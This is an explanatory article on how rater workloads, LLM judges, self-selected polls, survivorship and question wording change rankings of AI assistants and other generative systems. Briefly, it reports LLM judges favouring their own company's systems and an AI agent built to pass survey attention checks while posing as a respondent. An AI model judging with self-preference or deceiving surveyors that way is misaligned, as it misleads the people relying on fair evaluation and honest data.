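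In German, rankings were most stable when every rater did the same amount of work, but in Chinese they were most stable when a few raters did nearly all of it. Riley and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the raters disagreed, which they measured with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order.

| Average agreement between two raters (Kendall's tau) | German | Chinese |
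|---|---|---|
| Ranking of systems on a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking of systems over all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese raters disagreed a lot on individual documents but produced similar overall rankings. When one of them rated a large share of the documents, it hardly mattered which one, plausibly because the disagreements averaged out. This explanation is hard to test with six raters. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, clear guidelines and training. Equal workloads are also safer for satisfaction ratings, because people's tastes differ and a few raters with heavy workloads could decide the ranking.

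Normalization adjusts the scores after the survey to make raters comparable. The best method was the z-score, which subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. It helped a lot when workloads were unequal or when raters saw different mixes of systems, but usually only modestly when the design was good. It works best if everyone sees a similar mix of good and bad output. Z-scores can't help in a user survey where each person rates only one product, because a high score could mean either a generous rater or a good product.

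Riley and colleagues also asked whether a fixed budget should go on second ratings or on new documents. They compared surveys with one rating per translation against surveys with two ratings and half as many documents. The single-rating surveys were consistently more stable in both languages. For this comparison they drew new documents for every simulated survey, so the result includes the chance effects of choosing documents as well as raters.

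### More raters or more prompts?

Other studies recommend many ratings per item. A 2015 machine translation study by Graham and colleagues, cited by Riley and colleagues, concluded that at least 15 were necessary. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that more than ten were often best. Differences in what the ratings are for, and in whether the extra ones come from new people, explain much of the conflict.

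Graham and colleagues wanted an accurate score for each sentence, which requires more ratings per sentence. A ranking needs only an accurate average for each system, and random errors on single sentences largely cancel when averaged.

Pandita and colleagues simulated two AI models that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless. One model reproduced the spread of human opinion on each text, while the other added random errors. The researchers then looked for the fewest labels needed to show that the first was better. The answer depended on how they measured success. When a model only had to match the majority label, one or two labels per text worked best on the three largest datasets, with a total of 1,000 to 2,500 labels. When they compared the full spread of opinion, a total of 500 to 1,000 labels was enough, but each text needed 80 to 140 of them, because a single label can't show that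 people are split 60 to 40.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between more prompts and more raters per prompt to having 1,000 people try one restaurant meal each or 20 people try the same 50 meals. Researchers don't need to know how opinion splits on each prompt to estimate an average satisfaction score or a win rate, so the case for dozens of ratings per prompt doesn't apply to those measures.

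In the variance formula for the gap between two systems' average ratings, a second rating of a prompt by someone from the same panel reduces only the residual noise. Rating a new prompt reduces that noise just as much and also averages out the differences between prompts, so it is the better use of money if both ratings cost the same. This was the situation in the translation study, where the number of raters was fixed.

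Extra ratings from new people also average out differences in taste. The next table shows five ways to divide about 1,000 ratings per system. It uses the variances from Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji test (0.07 for taste and 0.64 for noise) and again assumes 0.2 for differences between prompts. Every rater scores all the systems on the prompts they see.

| Design | Different prompts | Ratings per prompt | Standard error of a gap |
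|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, all scoring the same 333 prompts | 333 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 100 raters, all scoring the same 10 prompts | 10 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 19 raters, all scoring the same 53 prompts | 53 | 19 | 0.13 |
| 10 raters, each scoring 100 prompts of their own | 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 100 raters, each scoring 10 prompts of their own | 1,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

If all raters must score the same prompts, the best ratio of raters to prompts equals the ratio of the taste variance to the prompt variance. Here that gives about 19 raters and 53 prompts. If the taste variance were four times as large, it would give about 37 raters and 27 prompts. But the last design is more than twice as precise as any of the others because it has both many raters and many prompts.

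In that design, no two people rate the same answer, so researchers can't measure agreement or easily spot careless raters. Having everyone also score the answers to a few shared prompts would solve this with little extra work. The design also requires 1,000 suitable prompts, which are easy to find for a general chatbot but harder for, say, a tool that summarises medical records.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Forest vs Tree*, illustrates the danger of relying on a few people for many labels. The original simulations treated labels on different texts as independent, although in practice the same people label many texts. The follow-up used a dataset in which the same people had labelled batches of 20 social media comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed from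 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures of success. One label per comment was still best for matching the majority, but on a set of chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had labelled, 40 labels per conversation worked best even for this measure.

A study of image generators gives similar evidence on the number of prompts. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues had people rate images that four models, all long superseded, had made from 1,000 captions. The researchers then drew smaller sets of captions 500 times. Consistent conclusions about the four models required more than 100 captions, and the researchers estimated that closely competing models would need more than 500. Many of the earlier papers they reviewed had used fewer than 100 images per model.

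They also collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images: 13 real photographs with captions, and 13 images that Stable Diffusion made from those captions. With only a few ratings per image, the generated images were sometimes rated as matching the captions better than the real photographs did. This shows that a small total number of ratings is unreliable, but not that extra ratings are better than extra images, because the number of captions stayed at 13.

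A thousand everyday captions would give a stable ranking, but not necessarily the right one for someone with difficult requests. GLIDE, for example, came last of four models at matching everyday captions, averaging 2.96 out of 5 against 3.55 for the next model. On DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts, it came second with 3.41, though the gaps between the bottom three were not significant.

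### Can automated judges stretch a small panel?

An automated judge is a language model that rates answers in place of a person. It may rank systems differently than people do. Collecting thousands of ratings from the same judge costs very little but won't correct that difference.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using both kinds of rating. The judge rates all N answers, people rate a random sample of n of them, and the human ratings correct the judge:

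estimate = average automated rating of all N answers + average of (human rating − automated rating) over the n answers that people rated

Suppose the automated judge gives 2,000 answers an average of 4.1, and on the answers that people also rated, people's scores average 0.3 lower than the judge's. The estimate is then 3.8. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimator because it is valid if either the model that predicts human ratings from automated ones is correct or the probability that each answer gets a human rating is correct. Researchers set that probability themselves, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but not invalid.

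How many human ratings this saves depends on R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the automated ratings predict. If n* human ratings alone would give the desired precision, rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number needed with the judge's help:

n = (1 − R²) ÷ (1/n* − R²/N)

In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and there are 2,000 automated ratings, so the study needs only 65 human ratings instead of 200. Even with unlimited automated ratings it would need 60, because people still have to measure the part that the judge can't predict. With 2,000 automated ratings, the number rises to 145 if R² is 0.3 and to 182 if it is 0.1.

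An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for satisfaction. No judge can predict a rater's mood or personal taste from the answer alone, so the highest achievable R² falls as raters disagree more. Kim assumes that people are rating something well defined and that their disagreement is just noise, and acknowledges that the method doesn't solve the problem of inconsistent raters. The method also doesn't add people to the panel, so if three people supply all 65 human ratings, the result still depends on their tastes.

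Researchers also have to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings. Directing human ratings to the kinds of answer that the judge predicts badly can reduce the number needed a little further, by up to 12.9% in Kim's calculations.

Han and Kim's study shows how much judges can differ. Five language models judged the same pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena visitors had voted on. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its preference changed with the order. They had fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the judgments, though they later dropped a sixth judge. The table counts the pairs, out of 23, for which each source reproduced the human preference in at least 95% of samples.

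| Source of verdicts | Pairs recovered with 25 verdicts | Pairs recovered with 100 or fewer | Pairs not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| Majority of the five models | 18 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 7 | 16 |

The two best judges needed fewer verdicts than people did, only 25 for 22 of the 23 pairs. But GPT-6 Luna failed to recover the human preference in 16 pairs, perhaps partly because its reasoning was turned off. The larger Claude models failed more often than the smaller one, so a buyer could not have found the best judges by choosing the most capable models. The larger models' verdicts may depend more on correctness than visitors' verdicts do. That would not necessarily make them worse, but they predict people's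 preferences poorly.

Checking one judge against another only partly helps. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, yet they got the same pair wrong. Some judges also favoured their own company's systems. Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of nine systems in human votes but fourth with the Opus and Sonnet judges.

Kim's estimator would probably have saved few human votes here, because even Flash-Lite, the judge closest to the voters, often disagreed with individual votes. Its agreement figures imply an R² of roughly 0.14, so matching 200 human votes would take about 175 human votes plus 2,000 of its verdicts. Han and Kim also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that correcting a judge's bias can't save more than half the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. The proof concerns accuracy, not taste, but Kim's example, which saves two-thirds,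 would need a judge that is better than the systems it evaluates.

Using only Flash-Lite's verdicts would have cost far less and given the right result for 22 of the 23 pairs. But Luna's verdicts were very unreliable, and the human votes were needed to tell which of the two judges to trust.

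## Who was asked, and does a larger sample correct a skewed one?

More raters make an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of people who take part. In YouGov's 2026 data on British users, ChatGPT leads on preference. Claude leads on satisfaction among everyone who has used a tool, but DeepSeek leads on satisfaction when only current users are counted.

YouGov put the questions to different people, so this isn't good evidence that the wording of a question changes the winner. The preference question went to more than 6,740 AI users, whatever tools they had tried. YouGov first asked them which tools they would consider, then which of those they liked or preferred using most. People can't choose a tool they have never heard of, and only 36.6% had heard of Claude, compared with 92.7% for ChatGPT.

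YouGov's accuracy scores show roughly how much this matters. Among all British AI users, ChatGPT has a net accuracy score of 7.3 and Claude 1.9. Among those who have heard of Claude, its score is 5.2. That equals 1.9 divided by 0.366, the share who have heard of it, so people who didn't know Claude had counted as neutral. Dividing ChatGPT's score by its own share gives 7.9, which halves its lead from 5.4 points to 2.7. In YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), the same adjustment cuts ChatGPT's lead from 15.9 points to about 8. For preference, it raises Claude from 4.3% to about 12% and ChatGPT from 30.0% to 32%, so being better known doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's lead on that measure.

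### How many users have left

DeepSeek has the most satisfied current users in Britain but ranks only seventh when former users count too. If the combined score is a weighted average of the two groups' scores, and w is the share of current users, then

combined = w × current + (1 − w) × former

w = (combined − former) ÷ (current − former)

The table applies this to the scores that Insurance Business reported. The last column shows what each combined score would be if every tool had ChatGPT's mix of current and former users.

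| Tool | Current users | Former users | Combined | Implied share of current users | Combined at ChatGPT's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 74.5 | 21.8 | 56.2 | 65% | 57.5 |
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 2.9 | 46.0 | 68% | 46.0 |
| Perplexity | 70.5 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 48% | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek | 77.2 | 14.7 | 35.1 | 33% | 57.0 |
| Apple Intelligence | 48.9 | 18.1 | 32.4 | 46% | 38.9 |
| Grok | 57.7 | −4.7 | 24.6 | 47% | 37.5 |

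With the same mix, DeepSeek would be nearly level with Claude, and Perplexity would overtake ChatGPT. The calculation assumes that YouGov used the same people and weights for the separate and combined scores. If it didn't, the shares would be somewhat off.

Which column is fairer depends on why people left. If two-thirds of DeepSeek's users gave up on it because it disappointed them, the low combined score is deserved, and reweighting it to match ChatGPT's mix of current and former users hides a real fault. If most of them tried it once out of curiosity, the combined score reflects how DeepSeek became known more than how well it works.

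In the US, Claude's published lead over Apple Intelligence is so small that the share of current users among each model's raters could decide the winner. Sellers's *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* gives Claude a combined score of 59.3 and Apple Intelligence 57.7. Current users make up an implied 63% of Claude's raters, 58% of Apple Intelligence's and 75% of ChatGPT's. If both models had ChatGPT's 75%, Claude would score 64.5 and Apple Intelligence 64.6.

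Chance could also explain the 1.6-point lead. Each tool in the US ranking had more than 530 raters. The margin of error of a net score is largest when nobody gives a neutral answer. With 530 raters, that maximum is about ±7 points for each tool, which would put the interval for Claude's lead between 8 points behind and 11 points ahead. The real margin is probably smaller, because some raters are neutral and either tool may have had more than 530 raters, but it would have to be several times smaller for the lead to be significant.

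Claude's 9.7-point lead over Gemini in Britain is more convincing. It would be statistically significant with about 600 raters per tool, even if none of them gave a neutral answer. Neither Insurance Business nor TechRadar reported how many people rated each tool.

### Who would recommend it?

American scores that YouGov published in mid-2026 contain another apparent contradiction. Claude leads on satisfaction with 62.5, ahead of Gemini (56.0) and ChatGPT (55.0). But ChatGPT leads on recommendation with 17.9, and Claude, with 10.5, is also behind Gemini.

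The recommendation scores probably don't come from users alone, because they are far too low. On its brand tracker, YouGov asks which brands people would recommend and which they would tell a friend to avoid, and people who don't know a product well can leave it out of both answers. YouGov describes the mid-2026 figures as the opinions of consumers who are aware of ChatGPT, and doesn't give a separate base for recommendation. If 15% of the people who know Claude have used it, a score of 10.5 could mean a net score of 70 among its users and zero among everyone else.

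YouGov's *Most Recommended Brands 2025* (2025) also ranks brands, but by the share of current customers who would recommend them, and the top ten American brands all score 89% or more. These percentages don't subtract people who would advise against the brand, so they aren't directly comparable with net scores, but most of the difference must come from leaving out people who have never been customers.

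### Users who stay

Surveys of current users can greatly overestimate satisfaction because dissatisfied users have already left, a problem called survivorship bias. In YouGov's US data, according to Sellers, ChatGPT's net score is 72.5 among current users, −2.8 among former users, and 53.5 for the two groups combined.

Surveying only current users distorts a ranking more when products lose their dissatisfied users at different rates. Suppose two assistants each satisfy 70 of the 100 people who try them. The first is a subscription, and 25 of its 30 dissatisfied users cancel. The second comes with a phone or an office computer, and only 5 of its 30 stop using it. Among current users, 93% would be satisfied with the first assistant (70 of 75) and 74% with the second (70 of 95).

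Some people use an AI product because they have to. In *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here’s Why)* (Harvey, 2026), readers who mainly used Copilot commented that their employers made them use it and that they would rather have Claude. Similarly, TechRadar says that people easily come across Siri and Alexa but have to seek out ChatGPT or Claude. Low scores for built-in assistants may partly reflect users who never chose them.

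Survivorship can also make satisfaction seem to grow with experience. If 60 of 100 new users are satisfied and half of the remaining dissatisfied users leave every three months, the satisfied share rises from 60% to 75% after three months and 86% after six, although nobody has changed their mind. Awan and colleagues suspected this effect among their long-term ChatGPT users.

Including former users, as YouGov does, removes much of this bias. But someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2024 is rating a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so the combined score mixes opinions of different versions. A product that has improved quickly will look worse than it is now, especially if many people tried it early.

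### Each product has its own kind of user

Even if no users have left, comparing products rated by their own users combines differences between the products with differences between the users, which statisticians call confounding. MeasuringU's three groups of users, for example, differed in technical skill as well as in which chatbot they rated.

Age is an obvious confounder. Among Americans who use AI, 10.6% of Gen Z prefer Claude and 4.4% prefer Copilot, compared with 1.4% and 12.3% of Baby Boomers and older people, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation*. ACSI's average satisfaction score is 69 for Gen Z and 74 for older users. If Gen Z made up 40% of one platform's raters and 10% of another's, the platforms would score 72.0 and 73.5 even if they satisfied people of the same age equally well. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the one between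 Copilot and Claude in ACSI's ranking.

Users of different models also differ in occupation and income. YouGov found that 7.5% of British knowledge workers prefer Claude, compared with 2.1% of frontline workers such as drivers and cooks. The polling firm Morning Consult found that Claude's recent gains came almost entirely from Americans with postgraduate degrees or incomes above $100,000. These users may have harder tasks and higher standards, which would lower Claude's score, or they may get more out of the same tool because they are better at using it, which would raise the score. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear.

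People also start using AI tools for different reasons. The British consumer organisation Which? found that 34% of Copilot users began using it in their personal life after using it at work, while 27% of Gemini users said it was the default option in an app. Among ChatGPT users, 46% chose it because it was well known. Quality of results was not a top reason for choosing any of the tools. Someone who picked a tool after comparing several is likely to rate it differently from someone who found it already installed, even if both get the same answers.

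### Two reader polls, two landslides

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as members of the technology communities where Awan and colleagues found most of their respondents. Reader polls go further and let people select themselves. In spring 2026, different assistants won two such polls by wide margins, one run by Android Authority (reported by Walker) and one by the AI newsletter The Neuron (reported by Harvey).

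| Source | Answers | Question | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority, June 2026 | over 2,000 | Which assistant do you prefer? | 71.5% | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| The Neuron, April 2026 | 3,143 | Which AI tool do you use most? | 14% | 46% | 25% |
| YouGov, US AI users, February to July 2026 | not published | Which do you like or prefer using most? | 18.2% | 6.1% | 33.7% |

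The usual formula gives both polls a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, yet their results for Gemini differ by more than 50 points. The polls asked slightly different questions, but many people presumably use their preferred assistant most. The difference in audiences explains far more of the gap. Walker noted that Android Authority's readers seem to use AI mainly on their phones, and Gemini is Google's assistant on Android. Readers of The Neuron often mentioned coding when they explained their votes for Claude, and Harvey acknowledged that these readers were a self-selected audience.

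Neither audience resembles the general public. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. Both polls may still be right about the readers who voted, and the results could reasonably interest someone with the same phone and habits. But it is a mistake to treat them as the opinion of AI users in general.

### What 2,000 votes are worth

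In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that splits the error of any sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

Here N is the number of people in the population, n is the number who answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether that person answered. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1 ÷ √N, and the identity gives the ordinary standard error. In a self-selected sample, ρ can be many times larger and still look negligible.

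Suppose there are 100 million AI users and 18.2% of them prefer Gemini, as in YouGov's US data. Android Authority's figure of 71.5% is then 53.3 percentage points too high. With 2,000 votes, the square-root term is about 224 and σ is 0.386, so ρ, the correlation between preferring Gemini and voting, is 0.006. A correlation this small can produce such a large error because so few users vote. About one in 12,700 people who prefer Gemini would have voted, compared with one in 143,500 other users.

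To find out what the votes are worth, one can ask how large a random sample would have the same average squared error. A random sample of size k has an average squared error of σ² ÷ k, so

k = σ² ÷ error² = 0.149 ÷ 0.284 ≈ 0.5

By this measure, 2,000 votes are worth less than one randomly chosen respondent. YouGov's figure is not a perfect benchmark, since Android Authority worded its question differently and has readers outside the US. But even if half of all AI users preferred Gemini, the votes would be worth only about five random respondents. If YouGov's figure were right and the correlation were ten times smaller, Android Authority's poll would be off by 5.3 points and worth about 52 random respondents.

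More votes would help only if they included people the poll had been missing. If 200,000 votes came from the same sort of reader, Gemini would still get about 71.5%, and the error would still be 53 points. In Meng's identity, the square root would fall to about 22, but ρ would rise to 0.06 because the same imbalance would affect a hundred times as many people. The calculated margin of error would still shrink from 2 points to 0.2.

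The same applies, to a lesser degree, to better surveys. If a panel is off by 3 points because of who joins it, it will still be off by 3 points on average with 10,000 raters. With 200 raters and a standard error of 3 points, chance and selection contribute equally to the error, so it makes sense to spend any extra money on reducing both.

### Raters who never used the product

Some answers come from people who aren't paying attention, or who claim to use products they have never tried. Paid respondents have a reason to lie about this when only users of a product qualify for a survey. Such answers distort the results most for products with few users.

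Suppose that in a survey of about 2,000 people, 880 have used ChatGPT and 120 have used Claude, roughly matching Pew's percentages. Both tools have a true net score of 60. Another 20 people falsely claim to have used both and answer at random, so their net score is about zero. ChatGPT's score falls to 58.7 and Claude's to 51.4. These 20 people, 1% of the sample, have created a gap of about 7 points between two equally satisfying products.

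Epoch AI and Ipsos used an invented product to catch people who gave false answers. The questionnaire in Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* asks which services people have used in the past seven days, and its list includes "Clarity by Axiom AI", which does not exist. Epoch AI removed anyone who selected it and, in the first wave, anyone who reported a subscription to it.

| Survey wave, 2026 | Respondents | Removed |
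|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 25 (1.2%) |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 17 (0.8%) |
| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 1 (0.1%) |

These numbers are small, but each wave also had only about 50 to 90 Claude users. If all 25 people removed from the first wave had also ticked Claude, keeping them would have raised Claude's estimated share of US adults from 3.0% to about 4.2%. That rise would be nearly as large as the one Epoch AI found between the first two waves, from 3.0% to 4.4%.

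The check misses many people who answer at random. The list has eleven named services, so someone who ticks three at random has a 27% chance of choosing Clarity. If all 25 people removed had answered this way, about 67 others would have gone undetected. But some of the 25 may have confused Clarity with a real product. Ipsos also recruits this panel with unusual care, by picking home addresses at random and inviting the people who live there, so the rates provide little evidence about panels that anyone can join for money.

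AI has made fake respondents harder to detect. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to answer surveys, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Listing an invented product to catch false claims of use may not stop such an agent, because a language model can tick only the real products. Asking for evidence of use, such as a screenshot of an account page, is harder to get around but also puts off honest users. A company's own customer list is the most reliable source of real users, but the company can't sample its rivals' customers in the same way to compare them.

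### What weighting can repair

Weighting gives more influence to people whom the sample underrepresents. If 80 of a product's 100 raters are under 35 but only half of its users are, each younger rater gets a weight of 0.625 and each older rater 2.5. The weighted average then has the right balance of ages, at some cost in precision. The equivalent number of equally weighted raters is

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 100² ÷ 156.25 = 64

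Weighting works only if the older people who answered have the same opinions, on average, as the older people who didn't. Epoch AI used a carefully drawn sample and still warns that people who didn't respond may differ in ways that weighting does not capture.

Weighting the Android Authority poll by age would hardly help. In YouGov's US data, Gemini is most popular with Gen X, where 22.8% of AI users prefer it, so even an audience made up entirely of Gen X would fall far short of the poll's 71.5%. Weighting by type of phone would help more, if the poll had recorded it, but would still treat people who read Android news and vote in polls as typical Android owners.

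Weighting can also give two products' raters the same mix of ages, occupations or current and former users, as in the recalculation for DeepSeek. This removes the effect of the characteristics researchers measured, but not the effect of patience or skill at writing prompts if nobody asked about them. Weighting also fails when a group has no raters. For instance, no Gen Z users in YouGov's US data named Alexa as their preferred tool, so weighting can't produce a Gen Z rating for Alexa.

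### What random assignment can repair

A panel test can avoid confounding by assigning systems to raters at random. The groups then differ only by chance, in both measured and unmeasured characteristics, and the ordinary standard error accounts for those differences. The test also avoids survivorship bias if researchers follow up everyone they assigned, but the bias returns if people who dislike their assigned system drop out before the final questionnaire.

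Random assignment doesn't make the panel representative. If researchers randomly assigned assistants to Android Authority's readers, they would learn which assistant those readers prefer, but other people's tastes might differ. The differences between age groups in HUMAINE show that such differences in taste can change a ranking. Random assignment also doesn't remove careless raters. If a fifth of the panel answers without looking, a true gap of 0.5 points shrinks to about 0.4, although the order stays the same on average.

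A randomised test also measures something different from a user survey. Suppose programmers give assistant A 4.5 points and everyone else gives it 3.5, while both groups give assistant B 3.9. If 10% of the panel are programmers, A averages 3.6 in a randomised test and ranks below B. If 80% of A's customers are programmers, A averages 4.3 in a user survey and ranks above B. A company choosing one assistant for a typical workforce should use the randomised test result. The survey correctly describes how satisfied A's customers are, but a buyer who isn't a programmer shouldn't expect to be as satisfied.

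## Do the wording and setting of a question change which system wins?

The frame of a question (its wording, order, labels and context) can change which system wins, but only if it raises some systems' scores more than others'. The next table gives invented scores for two assistants under three wordings.

| | "How satisfied are you with it?" | "How much do you enjoy using it?" | "How satisfied are you with its tone?" |
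|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Assistant B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| A's lead | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Asking about enjoyment raises both systems' scores by 0.3 points, so A still wins by 0.2. The higher scores would mislead only readers who compare them with scores from a survey that used the first wording. Asking about tone lowers A's score by 0.1 points and raises B's by 0.4, so B wins by 0.3.

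The frame-by-system effect is the change in one system's lead over another when the wording or setting of a question changes. It reverses their order only if it is larger than the lead and in the opposite direction, so near-ties are the easiest to reverse. An effect of 0.05 points could reverse the 0.02-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT in Awan and colleagues' survey, but not a gap of half a point.

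### Positive wording, agreement and question order

In a classic experiment on positive and negative wording, Levin and Gaeth (1988) had consumers rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The labels mean the same thing, but people who saw "75% lean" rated the beef more favourably. The difference shrank after people tasted the beef. Using the same positive wording for every chatbot in a survey would probably raise all the scores without changing the ranking.

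Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In an American experiment by Schuman and Presser, 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. The System Usability Scale limits this bias by making half its statements negative. Someone who strongly agrees with all ten statements gives a score of 50 out of 100, but would give the maximum if every statement were positive. Agreement bias mostly cancels out when the same people rate every system, but when each product's own users rate it, the bias can favour the product whose users agree more readily.

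Earlier questions also affect the answers to later ones. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The answers correlated at −0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. Later research found that such effects are usually much weaker. In a chatbot survey, asking about programming just before overall satisfaction would probably raise the satisfaction score of an assistant that writes good code. ACSI avoids this problem by asking about overall satisfaction first.

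These experiments didn't involve AI, so applying them to AI rankings is mostly extrapolation. The exception is the order of overall and specific questions, which *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested on text written by AI models that are now long superseded. One group of raters gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. A separate group first checked the same texts for specific errors, such as repetition and false statements, and then gave an overall score.

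| Source of the text | Overall score only | Overall score after error checks |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Human-written references | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The leader changed from Falcon to MPT, but this could easily be due to chance. Each score comes from about 180 texts with four ratings each. If ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 0.14-point change in Falcon's lead is a little under two standard errors. The true standard error is larger because one person could rate many texts. In a second experiment with a slightly different set of models, Command 52B came first in both groups.

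Checking for errors affected what raters paid attention to. For almost every type of error, overall scores were more closely related to the errors when raters had just looked for them. This could change the ranking if one system wrote well but made many factual mistakes.

### Four instructions for the same recordings

The most direct evidence that instructions can change the winner comes from synthetic speech. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) describes an experiment in which people rated the same recordings from three text-to-speech (TTS) systems under four sets of instructions. Under one set, people rated how natural the speech sounded on a scale labelled only with words such as "fair" and "good". Another explained each point of the scale, for example "somewhat natural speech". A third added a list of things to consider, including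 intonation and noise. Under the fourth, people rated distortion instead.

| System | Naturalness, short labels | Naturalness, explained labels | Naturalness, with a list | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 3.11 | 3.06 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Tacotron2 | 3.16 | 3.23 | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| VITS | 3.40 | 3.14 | 2.95 | 3.98 |

Recordings of a human speaker came first every time. Among the speech synthesis systems, VITS ranked highest under two sets of instructions and Tacotron2 under the other two. With the list, VITS came last.

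However, each set of instructions had its own panel of nine people, so differences in taste between the panels could also have changed the order. The published margins of about 0.1 points don't account for this, since they were calculated as if the roughly 450 ratings per system were independent.

If listeners' tastes vary as much as those of the raters in Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji test, the corrected standard error of the change in VITS's lead over Tacotron2 between two panels is roughly 0.19 points. The lead changed by 0.93 points between the distortion question and the naturalness question with a list, far too much to be chance. It changed by only 0.33 points between the short and explained labels, which could be chance.

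The convincing reversal is between questions about two different properties. VITS may produce speech that is less distorted but also less natural, in which case both rankings are correct. It is less clear whether rephrasing alone can reverse a ranking. People who had seen only the short labels said afterwards that they had considered mostly the things on the list, yet the two panels chose different winners.

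Readers often can't check which question raters answered. Chiang and colleagues found that 51 of 80 speech synthesis papers from a 2022 conference didn't include the instructions given to raters.

Ratings also depend on what raters hear just before a recording. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) tested Google voices on lines from conversations. The synthetic lines scored between 3.8 and 4.0 when played alone, and between 4.3 and 4.4 when raters first heard the previous line in another synthetic voice. Human recordings scored 4.6 to 4.7 either way.

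Context helped synthetic speech more than human speech and cut the gap between them by more than half, but it didn't reverse their order. Part of the change may come from the question's wording, since listeners rated how natural a line sounded when they heard it alone but how appropriate it was when it followed another line. Clark and colleagues didn't compare rival synthetic systems, so their results don't show whether context can change which one wins.

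In news reading, whole paragraphs scored lower than their sentences did when rated separately. A paragraph's score also correlated only weakly (0.30) with the average score of its sentences. Some of this is noise, because each recording had only eight ratings. But someone choosing a voice for audiobooks should still test it on long passages.

### What do raters think "quality" means?

Researchers may publish a ranking based on scores for "fluency" or "quality" without giving the question that raters answered. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of research on computer-written creative text, found that most papers omitted the question. According to Hosking and colleagues, a 2020 review by Howcroft and colleagues found wide variation in researchers' criteria and procedures. Two surveys that rank systems by "quality" may therefore measure different things.

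Ratings can differ even when two questions use near-synonyms. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, by Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 191 parents and other caregivers rated answers to questions about children's infections. They scored each answer on eight criteria and then gave their overall satisfaction. The criteria included thoroughness, defined as the level of detail and depth, and comprehensiveness, defined as the breadth of what the answer covered.

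Each extra point for thoroughness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.15, with the other criteria held constant. Each extra point for comprehensiveness multiplied them by only 1.05, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Many caregivers complained that answers were too long. But people's scores on the two criteria were probably correlated, and a statistical model can divide a shared effect between them rather arbitrarily. All the answers came from GPT-4o, so the study can't show that the choice of word changes which chatbot wins.

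Changing the criterion a question asks about most clearly risks changing the winner when the two criteria are nearly unrelated. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes an analysis of summaries in which human scores for language quality had almost no correlation with scores for how well the summary covered the original. A ranking of systems by one of these criteria is a poor guide to their ranking by the other.

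Instructions can also openly favour one style. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments of AI answers, told raters to slightly prefer the shorter answer when they considered two answers tied. Suppose two systems are equally good, one always writes shorter answers, and a fifth of comparisons would be ties. If raters follow the rule, the system with shorter answers wins 60% of comparisons. The rule is reasonable for someone who values brevity, but a reader who doesn't know about it would think that system was better in general.

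Researchers seldom check for such effects. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), citing Schoch and colleagues (2020), notes that studies with human raters rarely report how cognitive biases may have influenced the results.

### Brand names and AI labels

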